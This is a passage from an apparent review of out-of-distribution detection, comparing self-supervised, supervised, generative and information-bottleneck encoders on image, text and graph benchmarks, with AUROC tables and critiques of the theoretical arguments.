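| Encoder | CIFAR-100 (near), Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100, diffusion | House numbers (far), Mahalanobis | House numbers, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv1 | 89.5 | 81.9 | 76.1 | 68.3 |
| DINOv2 | 95.2 | 89.4 | 82.9 | 69.8 |
| DINOv3 | 92.3 | 91.9 | 99.0 | 96.8 |
| Supervised ViT | 86.9 | 75.9 | 94.2 | 88.5 |

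Every DINO encoder beats the supervised ViT on near novelty with both detectors. On house numbers, DINOv1 and DINOv2 score at least 11 points lower than the supervised ViT. Du and colleagues found the opposite, that labels help most with near novelty. But they used labels for the familiar classes, while the supervised ViT was trained on labels for a different and much broader set of images.

House numbers, supposedly the easy case, are also harder to detect than CIFAR-100 with the first two DINO encoders. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) used CLIP codes rather than human judgement to measure the distances between datasets. House numbers were at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 and far from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. How far away a dataset seems to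 a person is thus a poor guide to where it lies in code space.

The full comparison has nine pairs of datasets, but the encoders differ clearly only on the two in the table. On the other seven, all four encoders score at least 99.6% with the Mahalanobis detector. The paper reports an average of 98.9% for the supervised ViT, close to DINOv3's 99.0%, but the ViT's nine scores average 97.8%. This is still higher than the averages for DINOv2 (97.5%) and DINOv1 (96.1%).

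The amount of pretraining data grew along with the scores. The first DINO was trained on about 1.3 million ImageNet images, DINOv2 on 142 million and DINOv3 on about 1.7 billion. The training method also changed between generations, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the objective.

ImageNet-200 provides a harder test, with two collections of near novelty called SSB-hard and NINCO. Small classifiers trained from scratch on the 200 familiar classes have results on the same test, in the work of Genç and colleagues and Järve and colleagues. The average AUROCs were:

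| Encoder | Training | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 200 labelled classes, cross-entropy | Prediction entropy | 83.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 200 labelled classes, cross-entropy | Nearest neighbour | 81.6 |
| DINOv3, small | 1.7 billion images, no labels | Mahalanobis | 70.7 |
| DINOv3, base | 1.7 billion images, no labels | Mahalanobis | 79.7 |
| DINOv3, large | 1.7 billion images, no labels | Mahalanobis | 88.7 |

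The large DINOv3 encoder beats the classifier by about five points, a strong result for a detector that uses no labels. But the small and base versions score lower than the classifier, a modest network trained with labels on far fewer images. With the diffusion score, the base version reaches 83.4% and matches the classifier. Yang, Yu and Desell found that classifiers are better than encoders trained without labels at detecting new classes from the same dataset. The DINOv3 results suggest that enough scale can overcome this disadvantage, at least on this benchmark.

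Larger encoders don't always detect out-of-distribution data better. Moving from the small to the large DINOv3 raises the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 86.4% to 97.0% but lowers it on house numbers from 99.7% to 98.3%.

### The case for masked reconstruction

*Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (2023) makes the strongest claim for a generative objective in this setting. It introduced MOOD, a detector whose encoder learns by masked image modelling, and reported the best results at the time on four kinds of test, including near novelty. The paper argues that reconstruction explains these results because it pushes the network to learn the real distribution of the data, whereas a classifier can rely on whatever separates its classes. This is similar to the one-pixel argument of Choi and colleagues.

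MOOD wasn't a clean test of that idea because, according to its successor, *MOODv2* (2024), it needed fine-tuning on each familiar dataset. Its codes therefore reflected both masked pretraining and fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the scores how much the masked pretraining contributed. *MOODv2* reports that a well-prepared masked encoder detects novel images very well without this fine-tuning, which is better evidence for the idea.

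Mixed training is common among encoders described as "masked". De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) list the public checkpoints they tested in *Representation Trajectories Matters*. Eight of these began with masked pretraining, and the names of six show that they were later fine-tuned on ImageNet class labels. Of the other two, EVA-02 learned to reconstruct the features of an image–text model, so captions influenced its codes indirectly, and the plain MAE learned from pixels alone. A study that sorted encoders by their first stage of training would count all eight as evidence about reconstruction, even though labels or captions influenced seven of them.

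### Novel to the detector but not to the encoder

An encoder pretrained on broad data may have already seen the classes used as novel in a benchmark. SSB-hard, for example, takes its classes from ImageNet-21k, which contains the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes and many others. Judging by their names, 15 of the 38 encoders in the main comparison by De la Jara and colleagues were trained on ImageNet-21k labels, so they may have been trained to recognize some of the "novel" classes in SSB-hard.

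Feature collapse is a danger because nothing in training teaches the encoder to separate novel inputs from familiar ones. An encoder trained on both may have learned to separate them. Its success shows that a detector can pick out a subset of what the encoder has already seen, which is useful to a shop that sells only clothing. It doesn't show how well the detector would handle something that was in no dataset, such as a new disease on a scan.

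One response is to test on images that can't have been in the training set. *MOODv2* uses recent collections of unnatural images for this reason, but these differ from photographs in many ways, which makes the test easier. A better test would hold out whole classes from the pretraining data and use them as near novelty, but this requires retraining a large encoder.

The problem is harder to see without labels, because nobody has a complete list of what 1.7 billion images show. They almost certainly include cars, birds and most other objects in standard benchmarks. Part of DINO's lead over a supervised encoder may therefore come from training data that covers more of the test's subject matter.

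### Large differences among classifiers

Even among networks trained only with labels, the choice of loss can affect detection as much as the choice between a classifier and DINO. On ImageNet-200, Genç and colleagues got 83.5% on near novelty with cross-entropy and 74.4% with triplet loss, which pulls codes of the same class together and pushes other classes away. This 9-point gap is much larger than the standard deviations across repeated runs, which were about 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the results for all four of their losses were within one point of each other. They also used different detection scores for different losses, so the ImageNet-200 gap doesn't come from the codes alone.

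The training recipe matters too. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 ImageNet models. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's summary, all 56 are ResNet-50 networks, and none of the 21 detectors was best for every recipe. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy from adversarially trained models to the standard recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of training images. A more accurate classifier therefore doesn't always have a better code for detection.

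A detector's default settings can also bias such comparisons, because researchers usually tune them on a network trained with the standard recipe. *One Model, Many Behaviors* therefore follows the OpenOOD benchmark's procedure and tunes the settings on a separate validation set of familiar and novel images. This is fairer to unusual encoders, but it gives the detector information that a deployed service may not have.

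Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best kind of score depends on the geometry of the code. For convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best when the novel data was similar to the familiar data, and distance-based scores became more competitive as the similarity decreased. For vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured the error in reconstructing a new code from the main directions of the familiar codes.

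They then tried to predict, from the training codes alone, which scores would work well. They used eight measurements of neural collapse, the tendency of each class to shrink to a point, to shortlist scores for each classifier. Choosing from the shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best available result by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single score. These figures come from a measure that also counts the classifier's mistakes, so they aren't comparable with AUROCs.

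All the encoders in that study were trained on labels, so it doesn't directly test generative codes. But it does show why training objectives are hard to compare. Using the same score for every encoder favours those whose geometry suits that score, while choosing the best score for each encoder gives each one several chances to do well. A convincing comparison would report results from both approaches.

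### Information lost before the last layer

A detector can use an encoder's earlier layers as well as its final code. By the data-processing argument, each layer can lose information about novelty but can't recover what has already been lost. De la Jara and colleagues tested whether earlier layers contain evidence that the usual scores miss.

Their method records an image's code at every layer and subtracts the average code of the predicted class at that layer. A small network, trained on familiar images, predicts each layer's remainder from the one before. The detector adds up the prediction errors, scaled by their usual size, and combines the part of this "surprise" that the ordinary score doesn't already predict with the ordinary score. The weight of 0.3 is the same for all encoders. The average FPR@95, where lower is better, was:

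| Score on the final code | Near, alone | Near, with surprise | Far, alone | Far, with surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 42.9% | 40.8% | 24.8% | 19.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 43.6% | 38.0% | 24.1% | 13.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 51.9% | 46.6% | 29.2% | 18.5% |

The averages cover 38 frozen encoders on four benchmarks, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. Only five of the 38 (MAE, EVA-02, DINOv2 and two versions of CLIP) were trained without class labels, so the table mainly describes classification codes. On near novelty, even the best combination misses more than a third of the novel images.

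The earlier layers help more with far novelty than with near novelty. De la Jara and colleagues suggest that a new class resembling a familiar one often follows the same path through the network, so little about it looks unusual. Very different images also differ in the low-level features that early layers respond to.

For DINOv2 and the two CLIP models, surprise reduced the nearest-neighbour score's FPR@95 by 13.0 points on average, compared with 8.8 points over all 38 encoders. The gain was not largest for classifiers, even though their training gives the strongest incentive to discard information. The final codes of DINOv2 and CLIP evidently also leave out useful information or hold it in a form that the distance doesn't capture. The researchers caution that the checkpoints differ in pretraining, size and optimisation, so differences between families don't isolate a cause.

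### Generative models over other encoders' codes

A detector can use a generative model without using a generative code, like the diffusion density that Järve and colleagues fitted to a classifier's codes. It did about as well as the nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-10 and much worse on ImageNet-200:

| Familiar data | Novelty | Diffusion density (after mapping to noise) | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
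| CIFAR-10 | Near | 89.4 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 92.5 | 93.0 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 59.1 | 81.6 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 71.1 | 93.2 |

Both columns use the same codes, so the failure on ImageNet-200 comes from the density model. Giving the diffusion model the class of each code changed the AUROC by about 0.1 points on the CIFAR datasets and lowered it by 2 to 4 points on ImageNet-200. The labels had already shaped the codes, and supplying them again to the density model brought no benefit. The method was also slow to train, taking over three hours on a graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and nearly 19 hours for ImageNet-200.

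Barkley and colleagues use a diffusion model differently, to test whether a code is typical. The model estimates $s(z)$, the gradient of the log-density at $z$, from which they compute

$$T(z) = \frac{\|s(z)\|^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}\left(\nabla s(z)\right)}.$$

For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, $s(z) = -z$ and the denominator is $d$, so $T(z) = \|z\|^2/d$. This is close to 1 for a typical draw and equals 0 at the origin. The detector learns which values of $T$ are common among familiar codes and flags values that are unusually high or low.

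Applying this idea to codes instead of images makes a large difference. An earlier version that worked on pixels scored 47.7% at telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. On codes from the supervised ViT the score was 75.9%, and on codes from the large DINOv3 it was 96.9%. Neither encoder learned to reconstruct images, so the improvement shows how useful a good code is to a generative density, not how useful a generative objective is for learning the code. (The same results table gives WAIC only 14.3% on house numbers after training on CIFAR-10, although Choi and colleagues had reported nearly perfect detection.)

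With a strong enough encoder, the generative density adds little. On ImageNet-200, the Mahalanobis score was 9.3 points higher than the diffusion score with the small DINOv3, 3.7 points lower with the base version and 0.5 points higher with the large one. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as encoders improve. Three sizes of one encoder family are weak evidence for a general rule, but the paper's text results also support it.

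### Text encoders

Large language models provide a more direct test of generative training, because predicting the next word is a way of modelling the probability of a whole text:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

Qwen3, a family of language models from 2025, learned mainly this way. BERT, an older encoder, learned largely by filling in hidden words, much as MAE fills in hidden patches. To get one code per text, Barkley and colleagues averaged the network's internal vectors over all the words.

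They used two tests. In CLINC150, the familiar texts are requests to a digital assistant and the novel ones are requests outside its known purposes, so the style stays the same. In the other test, the familiar texts are film reviews from the SST dataset and the novel ones come from other collections, which differ in both topic and style. The AUROCs in per cent were:

| Frozen encoder | Requests, Mahalanobis | Requests, diffusion | Film reviews, Mahalanobis | Film reviews, diffusion |
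|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 81.5 | 96.5 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 86.7 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 90.3 | 90.0 | 95.1 | 94.9 |

On requests, where only the meaning is new, the largest Qwen3 beats BERT by 11 points with the Mahalanobis score. But BERT has the highest score of all on film reviews, so a larger and newer model isn't always better. The diffusion detector is far behind with the weaker encoders on this test but catches up at 4 billion parameters. The same convergence appeared with images.

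These codes came mostly from generative training, and they detect novel text well without labels. However, the table has no encoder of similar size trained only to classify, so it can't show whether a generative objective is better. The Qwen3 models were also trained further as chat assistants, and their pretraining text may include the public benchmarks.

A more controlled result appears among the older baselines, which Barkley and colleagues take from a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues. Here the starting network was always BERT and the score was always a Mahalanobis distance over twelve layers, while the extra training varied:

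| Extra training of BERT | Requests | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 93.3 |
| Fill in hidden words in familiar text | 77.8 | 93.6 |
| Tell familiar text from an auxiliary collection | 81.2 | 97.0 |
| Both | 82.1 | 98.1 |

On the two tests, additional generative training raised the AUROC by only 1.1 and 0.3 points, while the classification task raised it by 4.5 and 3.7 points. Combining the two did best on both tests. However, the classification task trained BERT to separate familiar text from other text, not to distinguish classes within the familiar data. Separating familiar text from other text is already close to the detection task, and training BERT to do it required an outside collection.

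A language model computes its own codes while it reads a prompt, so a detector can use them to reject the request before the model starts to answer. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the diffusion detector added about 5.4 milliseconds on one graphics card. Scores for the first few words were unstable because the detector had learned from averages over complete requests.

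## Can a classification code be improved, or the two objectives combined?

A classification code can detect novel images much better than the plain VIB does. In *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification*, Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) changed how a VIB learns its reference distribution. With the same labels and base network, the AUROC on house numbers rose from 71.5% to 98.6%, so the plain VIB's weakness on this test came from its design, not its labels. Giving a classifier extra information, through a second code or a reconstruction loss, also improves detection in some tests, though usually by less.

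### A codebook of reference distributions

Because a single Gaussian fits clustered codes badly, the Distance Aware Bottleneck (DAB) of Apostolopoulou and colleagues uses a codebook of $K$ Gaussians, $m_1, \ldots, m_K$, with shares $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_K$ that add up to 1. It measures the distance from an image's code distribution to each entry,

$$D_j(x) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,m_j(z)\big),$$

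and assigns the image mostly to the nearest entries:

$$a_j(x) = \frac{\pi_j\, e^{-\alpha D_j(x)}}{\sum_k \pi_k\, e^{-\alpha D_k(x)}}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the assignment sharper. If $J$ is the entry assigned to an image, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAB}} = C + \beta\, I(X;J) + \alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}[D_J(x)],$$

where $C$ is the label cross-entropy, as in the VIB. Training repeats four steps:

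1. Update the encoder and decoder by gradient descent, with the codebook fixed.
2. Recompute every image's assignment.
3. Move the codebook entries closer to the code distributions assigned to them.
4. Set each share $\pi_j$ to the average assignment to that entry.

If the codebook has only one entry, the method reduces to a VIB with a weight of $\alpha\beta$ on the rate. The codebook no longer compresses anything if it has one entry per training image.

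The detection score is the expected distance from the codebook,

$$S(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, D_j(x),$$

which has a closed form for Gaussians and needs one pass through the encoder. In the earlier one-dimensional example, familiar codes lay at −3 and +3, a novel code lay at 0, and every standard deviation was 0.5. A codebook with one entry on each cluster gives:

| Score | Familiar image (nats) | Novel image (nats) |
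|---|---|---|
| Rate, one Gaussian fitted to the training codes | 1.81 | 1.32 |
| Rate, mixture of two Gaussians | 0.69 | 13.85 |
| Distance from a codebook of two Gaussians | 0.00 | 18.00 |

The codebook score is close to the rate under a mixture. When $\alpha = 1$, the part of the loss that $\beta$ multiplies is, for one image,

$$-\ln \sum_j \pi_j\, e^{-D_j(x)} \;\ge\; D_{\text{KL}}\Big(q(z \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\sum_j \pi_j m_j(z)\Big).$$

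The right-hand side is the rate of a VIB with a mixture marginal, so the DAB's penalty is an upper bound on that rate and doesn't require sampling. The detection score also omits the information needed to identify the entry, which is the 0.69 nats in the table. Fischer's version of the bottleneck is similar but uses one reference distribution per class, whereas the DAB's network learns the groups itself.

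### Results with the same labels

Apostolopoulou and colleagues trained all their models on CIFAR-10 with the same large residual network and tested them on house numbers (far novelty) and CIFAR-100 (near novelty). The AUROCs, in per cent, are averages over ten runs:

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Classification accuracy | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VIB | 71.5 | 66.3 | 95.9 | 36.5 |
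| Ordinary classifier | 95.6 | 89.2 | 96.2 | 36.5 |
| Five classifiers combined | 97.0 | 91.6 | 96.6 | 182.4 |
| DAB | 98.6 | 92.2 | 95.9 | 36.5 |

The VIB's code marginal was a mixture of ten Gaussians and the DAB had ten codebook entries, so the number of reference distributions can't explain the gap. Both used eight-dimensional codes, and the DAB had only 72 more parameters. Apostolopoulou and colleagues credit the DAB's alternating training steps and its use of each image's whole code distribution, whereas their VIB was trained on a single sampled code. Both differences are present in the comparison, so we can't tell which mattered more.

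The plain VIB was also far worse than an ordinary classifier, which supports the earlier suspicion that it is a poor representative of classification codes. Its score on house numbers (presumably its rate) had a reported spread of 8.1 points, compared with 0.4 for the DAB. A spread that large is another reason to doubt the 2019 results, which came from single training runs.

The improved score follows the classes closely, although the codebook doesn't use them directly. During training, each entry came to hold images of one class, with a few exceptions, such as some cats assigned to an entry that mostly held dogs. Misclassified images lay further from the codebook than correctly classified ones, near novelty lay further still, and far novelty lay furthest. The distance detected the classifier's mistakes on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 93.0%, compared with 95.1% for the five-classifier ensemble.

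The method also works on a pretrained classifier. For ImageNet, Apostolopoulou and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 and trained three additional layers, a label decoder, and a codebook of 1,000 entries on its output. This detector scored 73.2% on ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 novel images, and fine-tuning the whole network raised the score only to 74.3%. An ensemble of five networks scored 64.2%. ImageNet-O comes from a 2021 paper on natural adversarial examples, so it may be especially hard for the ensemble, whose score depends on class probabilities. The small benefit from fine-tuning suggests that the frozen classifier's code already held most of the information the detector used.

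The study didn't compare the improved classification code with a VAE, so the results don't show that it would beat a generative code. But a generative code would have to perform much better to match these results than to match those of the 2019 VIB.

### The argument that compression helps

Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026) argue in *What Information Matters?* that a network should discard information that isn't needed to predict the label, because its predictions then differ more between familiar and novel inputs. Their networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network, using each node's features $X$ and its links $A$. A node can be novel because its features, its links or its class are unfamiliar.

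The argument starts by rewriting the bottleneck objective:

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta I(X,A;Z) = (1-\beta)\,I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X,A;Z \mid Y).$$

The last term is the superfluous information. For a deterministic encoder it equals $H(Z \mid Y)$, the variation among codes of the same class. Wang and colleagues reason that less variation within each class produces more confident predictions on familiar nodes. Since the encoder never learned to compress novel nodes, their codes should retain more irrelevant variation and lead to less certain predictions. Hence the entropy gap,

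$$H(Y \mid Z_{\text{familiar}}) \ll H(Y \mid Z_{\text{novel}}).$$

The theorem requires an optimal encoder and a $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and even under those conditions the proof has gaps. The prediction entropy $H(Y \mid Z)$ on familiar data is lowest when $I(Y;Z)$ is highest, and by the paper's own description, ordinary supervised training maximises $I(Y;Z)$. At its optimum, supervised training therefore reaches the lowest possible entropy on the training distribution, and compression can't reduce it further. Low variation within classes doesn't guarantee confidence either, because a constant code has no variation but carries no information about the label.

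The part about novel inputs is weaker still. The proof assumes that uncertainty will be higher on those inputs because the encoder wasn't trained on them. Choi and colleagues' one-pixel task is a counterexample, because its best compressed code leads to predictions that are as confident for random static as for familiar images.

The experiments support the argument better than the proof does. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of small graph network with ordinary cross-entropy or with a VIB loss. Their detection score is the energy, which they compute from the classifier's raw outputs in the same way as the energy-based classifiers described earlier. They then average each node's energy with those of its neighbours, on the assumption that linked nodes tend to come from the same source. The results, in per cent, were:

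| Dataset | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, VIB loss | FPR@95, cross-entropy | FPR@95, VIB loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 91.2 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 22.2 |
| Citeseer (papers) | 84.9 | 91.5 | 60.9 | 37.4 |
| Pubmed (papers) | 93.8 | 96.6 | 37.7 | 16.9 |
| Twitch (gamers, by region) | 66.3 | 73.5 | 81.2 | 67.3 |
| ogbn-Arxiv (papers, by date) | 70.6 | 72.2 | 87.9 | 84.9 |

Compression improves every result, and classification accuracy changes by less than two points. Averaging over neighbours doesn't account for the whole gain, since the AUROC of the raw energy on Twitch was 51.2% after ordinary training and 70.6% after VIB training. Compression may act as regularisation, because the rate penalty and the noise in the code discourage the network from relying on accidental patterns in one training graph.

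These results use scores computed from the classifier's outputs. The rate is part of the training loss, but the detector doesn't use it, so the table doesn't show whether compression makes the rate a better score. The energy also isn't exactly the quantity in the theorem, because it can change while the prediction entropy stays the same.

The evidence for images is mixed. In 2018, the VIB's prediction entropy was a better detector than an ordinary classifier's on three of the four novel sets, but in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Ardizzone and colleagues, the two entropies rose by about the same amount.

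### A different bound on the information

One could also change how a bottleneck estimates information. Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025), in *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, derive a lower bound on mutual information from a simple classification task. A discriminator receives pairs $(u,v)$, some genuine and some shuffled, and learns to tell them apart. If its cross-entropy is $\mathcal{L}$, then

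$$I(U;V) \;\ge\; \Xi(\ln 2 - \mathcal{L}), \qquad \Xi(s) \approx 1.15 \ln\frac{\ln 2 + s}{\ln 2 - s}.$$

$\ln 2 - \mathcal{L}$ is a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between genuine and shuffled pairs, a symmetric divergence related to the KL divergence. If the discriminator only guesses, its cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}$ is $\ln 2$ and the bound is zero. At a cross-entropy of 0.3 nats, the mutual information between the variables is at least about 1.5 nats. If the pairs consist of codes and labels, the bound applies to $I(Y;Z)$, the predictive term of the bottleneck.

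Dorent and colleagues also apply their bound to the information bottleneck. A better estimate of the label information could improve training, but it doesn't directly determine where the codes of novel inputs fall. Gaussian noise would be a poor test of whether the bound improves detection, because the plain VIB trained on MNIST already detected such noise almost perfectly in 2019, even though it performed poorly on flipped digits.

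### A second code for the remaining evidence

A classifier that recognises dogs by their heads may be confident that any object vaguely resembling a dog's head is a dog. *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zhao and Cao, 2022) adds a second network that must recognise the same classes from other evidence, such as the body. Both networks train on labels, so the method broadens a classification code without adding a generative objective.

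The first network is an ordinary pretrained classifier with code $d$, and it stays frozen. The second produces a code $\mu(x)$, which the method modifies to make it less like $d$:

$$c = \mu - \epsilon\left(\Sigma d + (\mu^\top d)\,\mu\right).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the first network's codes, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, usually 0.001. The formula comes from averaging many possible codes around $\mu$ and giving lower weight to those that point in the same direction as $d$. Training minimises only the cross-entropy of the modified code,

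$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(y \mid c)].$$

The detector averages the two networks' class probabilities and takes the highest:

$$S(x) = \max_y \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(y \mid c) + p(y \mid d)\right].$$

In this case a low score indicates novelty. Suppose the first network gives a familiar photograph a 95% probability of being a dog and the second gives it 90%. The score is the average, 92.5%. For a bag with a head-like shape, the first network might also give "dog" 95%, while the second gives "bag" 60% and "dog" 10%. The average for "dog" is still the highest, but the disagreement brings it down to 52.5%, which is low enough for the detector to flag the image as novel.

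The information-theoretic justification fits the method poorly. Zhao and Cao assume that the two codes divide the label information between them:

$$I(X;Y) = I(D;Y) + I(C;Y).$$

But either the head or the body alone may be enough to identify a dog. With ten equally common classes, each code could then carry all 3.32 bits of class information, and the right-hand side would be twice the left. A second code can help because its evidence repeats the first code's for familiar images but conflicts with it for novel ones.

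On eight novel datasets, the average AUROCs in per cent were:

| Trained on | First network alone | Both networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.7 | 81.9 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 classes) | 75.2 | 76.9 |

Two networks could outperform one for reasons unrelated to complementary information, so comparing the pair with ordinary ensembles is more informative than comparing it with a single network. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero turns the method into an ensemble of two independent networks, and Zhao and Cao found that increasing $\epsilon$ from zero gradually improved detection up to a point. On both training sets, an ordinary ensemble needed about five networks to approach their pair's score. The gain therefore comes at least partly from making the second code different from the first.

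Alone, the two codes detected novel images about equally well, though the second was slightly better at detection and slightly worse at classification. The combination beat both. This fits the idea that evidence less useful for classification can still help detection. But Zhao and Cao don't measure how much information the codes share, and both codes can still miss a feature that training on class labels doesn't lead them to keep.

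### Reconstruction added to classification

A reconstruction loss can preserve such a feature. The combined objective has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = C + \beta R + \lambda D,$$

which is the VIB loss plus a weighted distortion. In the earlier example, a classifier needed only an object's shape, and 5% of familiar objects were blue. Storing the colour added 0.29 bits to the rate. If the distortion is the negative log-probability of the object, storing the colour also reduces the distortion by 0.29 bits, because the decoder no longer has to guess. The total changes by

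$$0.29\,(\beta - \lambda) \text{ bits},$$

so the combined objective keeps the colour, and with it the ability to detect blue objects, whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. Adding reconstruction still doesn't help with a feature that never varies in training.

Wang and colleagues' full method, TIDE, contains a loss of this kind. It aims to make a node's features and links independent once the joint code is known,

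$$I(A;X \mid Z) \to 0,$$

so that the code holds whatever connects the two. In practice, a small network reconstructs the node's features from the code, and training penalises the squared error. (One of the paper's formulas has the opposite sign, which would reward poor reconstruction, but its caption and the preceding derivation agree on the penalty.)

Adding this term to the VIB loss raised the AUROC on Twitch from 73.5% to 87.6% and lowered the FPR@95 from 67.3% to 49.9%. Accuracy hardly changed. On the four citation networks, the AUROC rose by about half a point or less. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger correlation between features and links on Twitch, where the novel nodes come from other regions' networks. In Citeseer and Pubmed, the two citation datasets they describe as synthetic, much of the novelty comes from artificial changes to features or links.

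The ablation is useful because it keeps the underlying classifier and score the same. It shows that reconstruction can add information that a compressed classification code lacks, but the benefit depends heavily on the dataset. The code is still mainly a classification code, and the distortion covers only the node's features, so this doesn't test a VAE.

TIDE also trains one auxiliary network on features alone and another on links alone, and penalises the joint code for sharing information with them. The detector doesn't use either network. These penalties raised the AUROC on Twitch further, to 89.7%, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. On the other datasets, the extra gain was again less than half a point.

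Wang and colleagues then added the whole TIDE objective to DeGEM, an existing energy-based detector for graphs. AUROC rose in all seven reported settings, by 0.04 to 4.4 points. This is further evidence that label-based compression and energy-based modelling can work together, but the experiment adds several losses at once, so it doesn't isolate the bottleneck's contribution.

### Constructing features for detection

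Labels and reconstruction are both indirect targets for detecting novel inputs. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which extends a 2025 conference paper, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) define a code by how well it separates the two sources. They start from the code $z$ of a trained network and look for a transformed code $t$, drawn from a distribution $p(t \mid z)$.

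Let $N$ again be 1 for a novel input and 0 for a familiar one, and let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the corresponding distributions of $t$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_1 \| p_0) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \| p_1)\big] + \alpha\big[I(Z;T) - \beta I(T;N)\big].$$

The KL terms push the distributions apart. The remaining terms form an information bottleneck that preserves information about novelty, whereas a VIB preserves information about the label. A feature that is useless for telling shirts from shoes can therefore remain in the code if it distinguishes clothing from digits.

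By the data-processing inequality, no transformation of the codes can raise the KL divergence between familiar and novel ones, so Mondal and colleagues are not quite right to justify the bottleneck by saying that, without it, one could choose features that lie arbitrarily far apart. For example, if familiar codes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel ones have mean 2 and the same variance, the two KL terms add up to 4 nats. Multiplying every code by 100 moves the groups further apart but leaves the total at 4. Many transformations reach this maximum, however, so the loss still needs another term to choose between them.

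To make the optimisation practical, they treat each number in the code separately and assume that the numbers are independent within each source. The average output for each input value then gives a shaping function, a rule for adjusting the classifier's internal values before computing a score. The theory connects several existing rules to different assumptions:

| Rule | When the theory favours it |
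|---|---|
| Clip large values | Stronger compression, suited to noisier novel data |
| Reduce the output for very large values | Weaker compression |
| Remove small values | Novel values with heavier tails |

Mondal and colleagues use this analysis to derive a new shaping function made of straight-line segments. They report that it ranked in the top three of 21 methods on every combination of dataset and network in their benchmarks, which include both semantic and covariate shift. Because the method works on an already trained network, it can't recover information that the encoder has lost.

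The loss also needs a distribution for the novel inputs, which someone building a detector normally doesn't have. In Li and colleagues' one-dimensional example, where the novel inputs had a mean of 2, ranking inputs by their value gave an AUROC of 92.1%, compared with 85.5% for ranking them by their distance from zero. If the mean were −2 instead, ranking by value would give only 7.9%, while ranking by distance would still give 85.5%.
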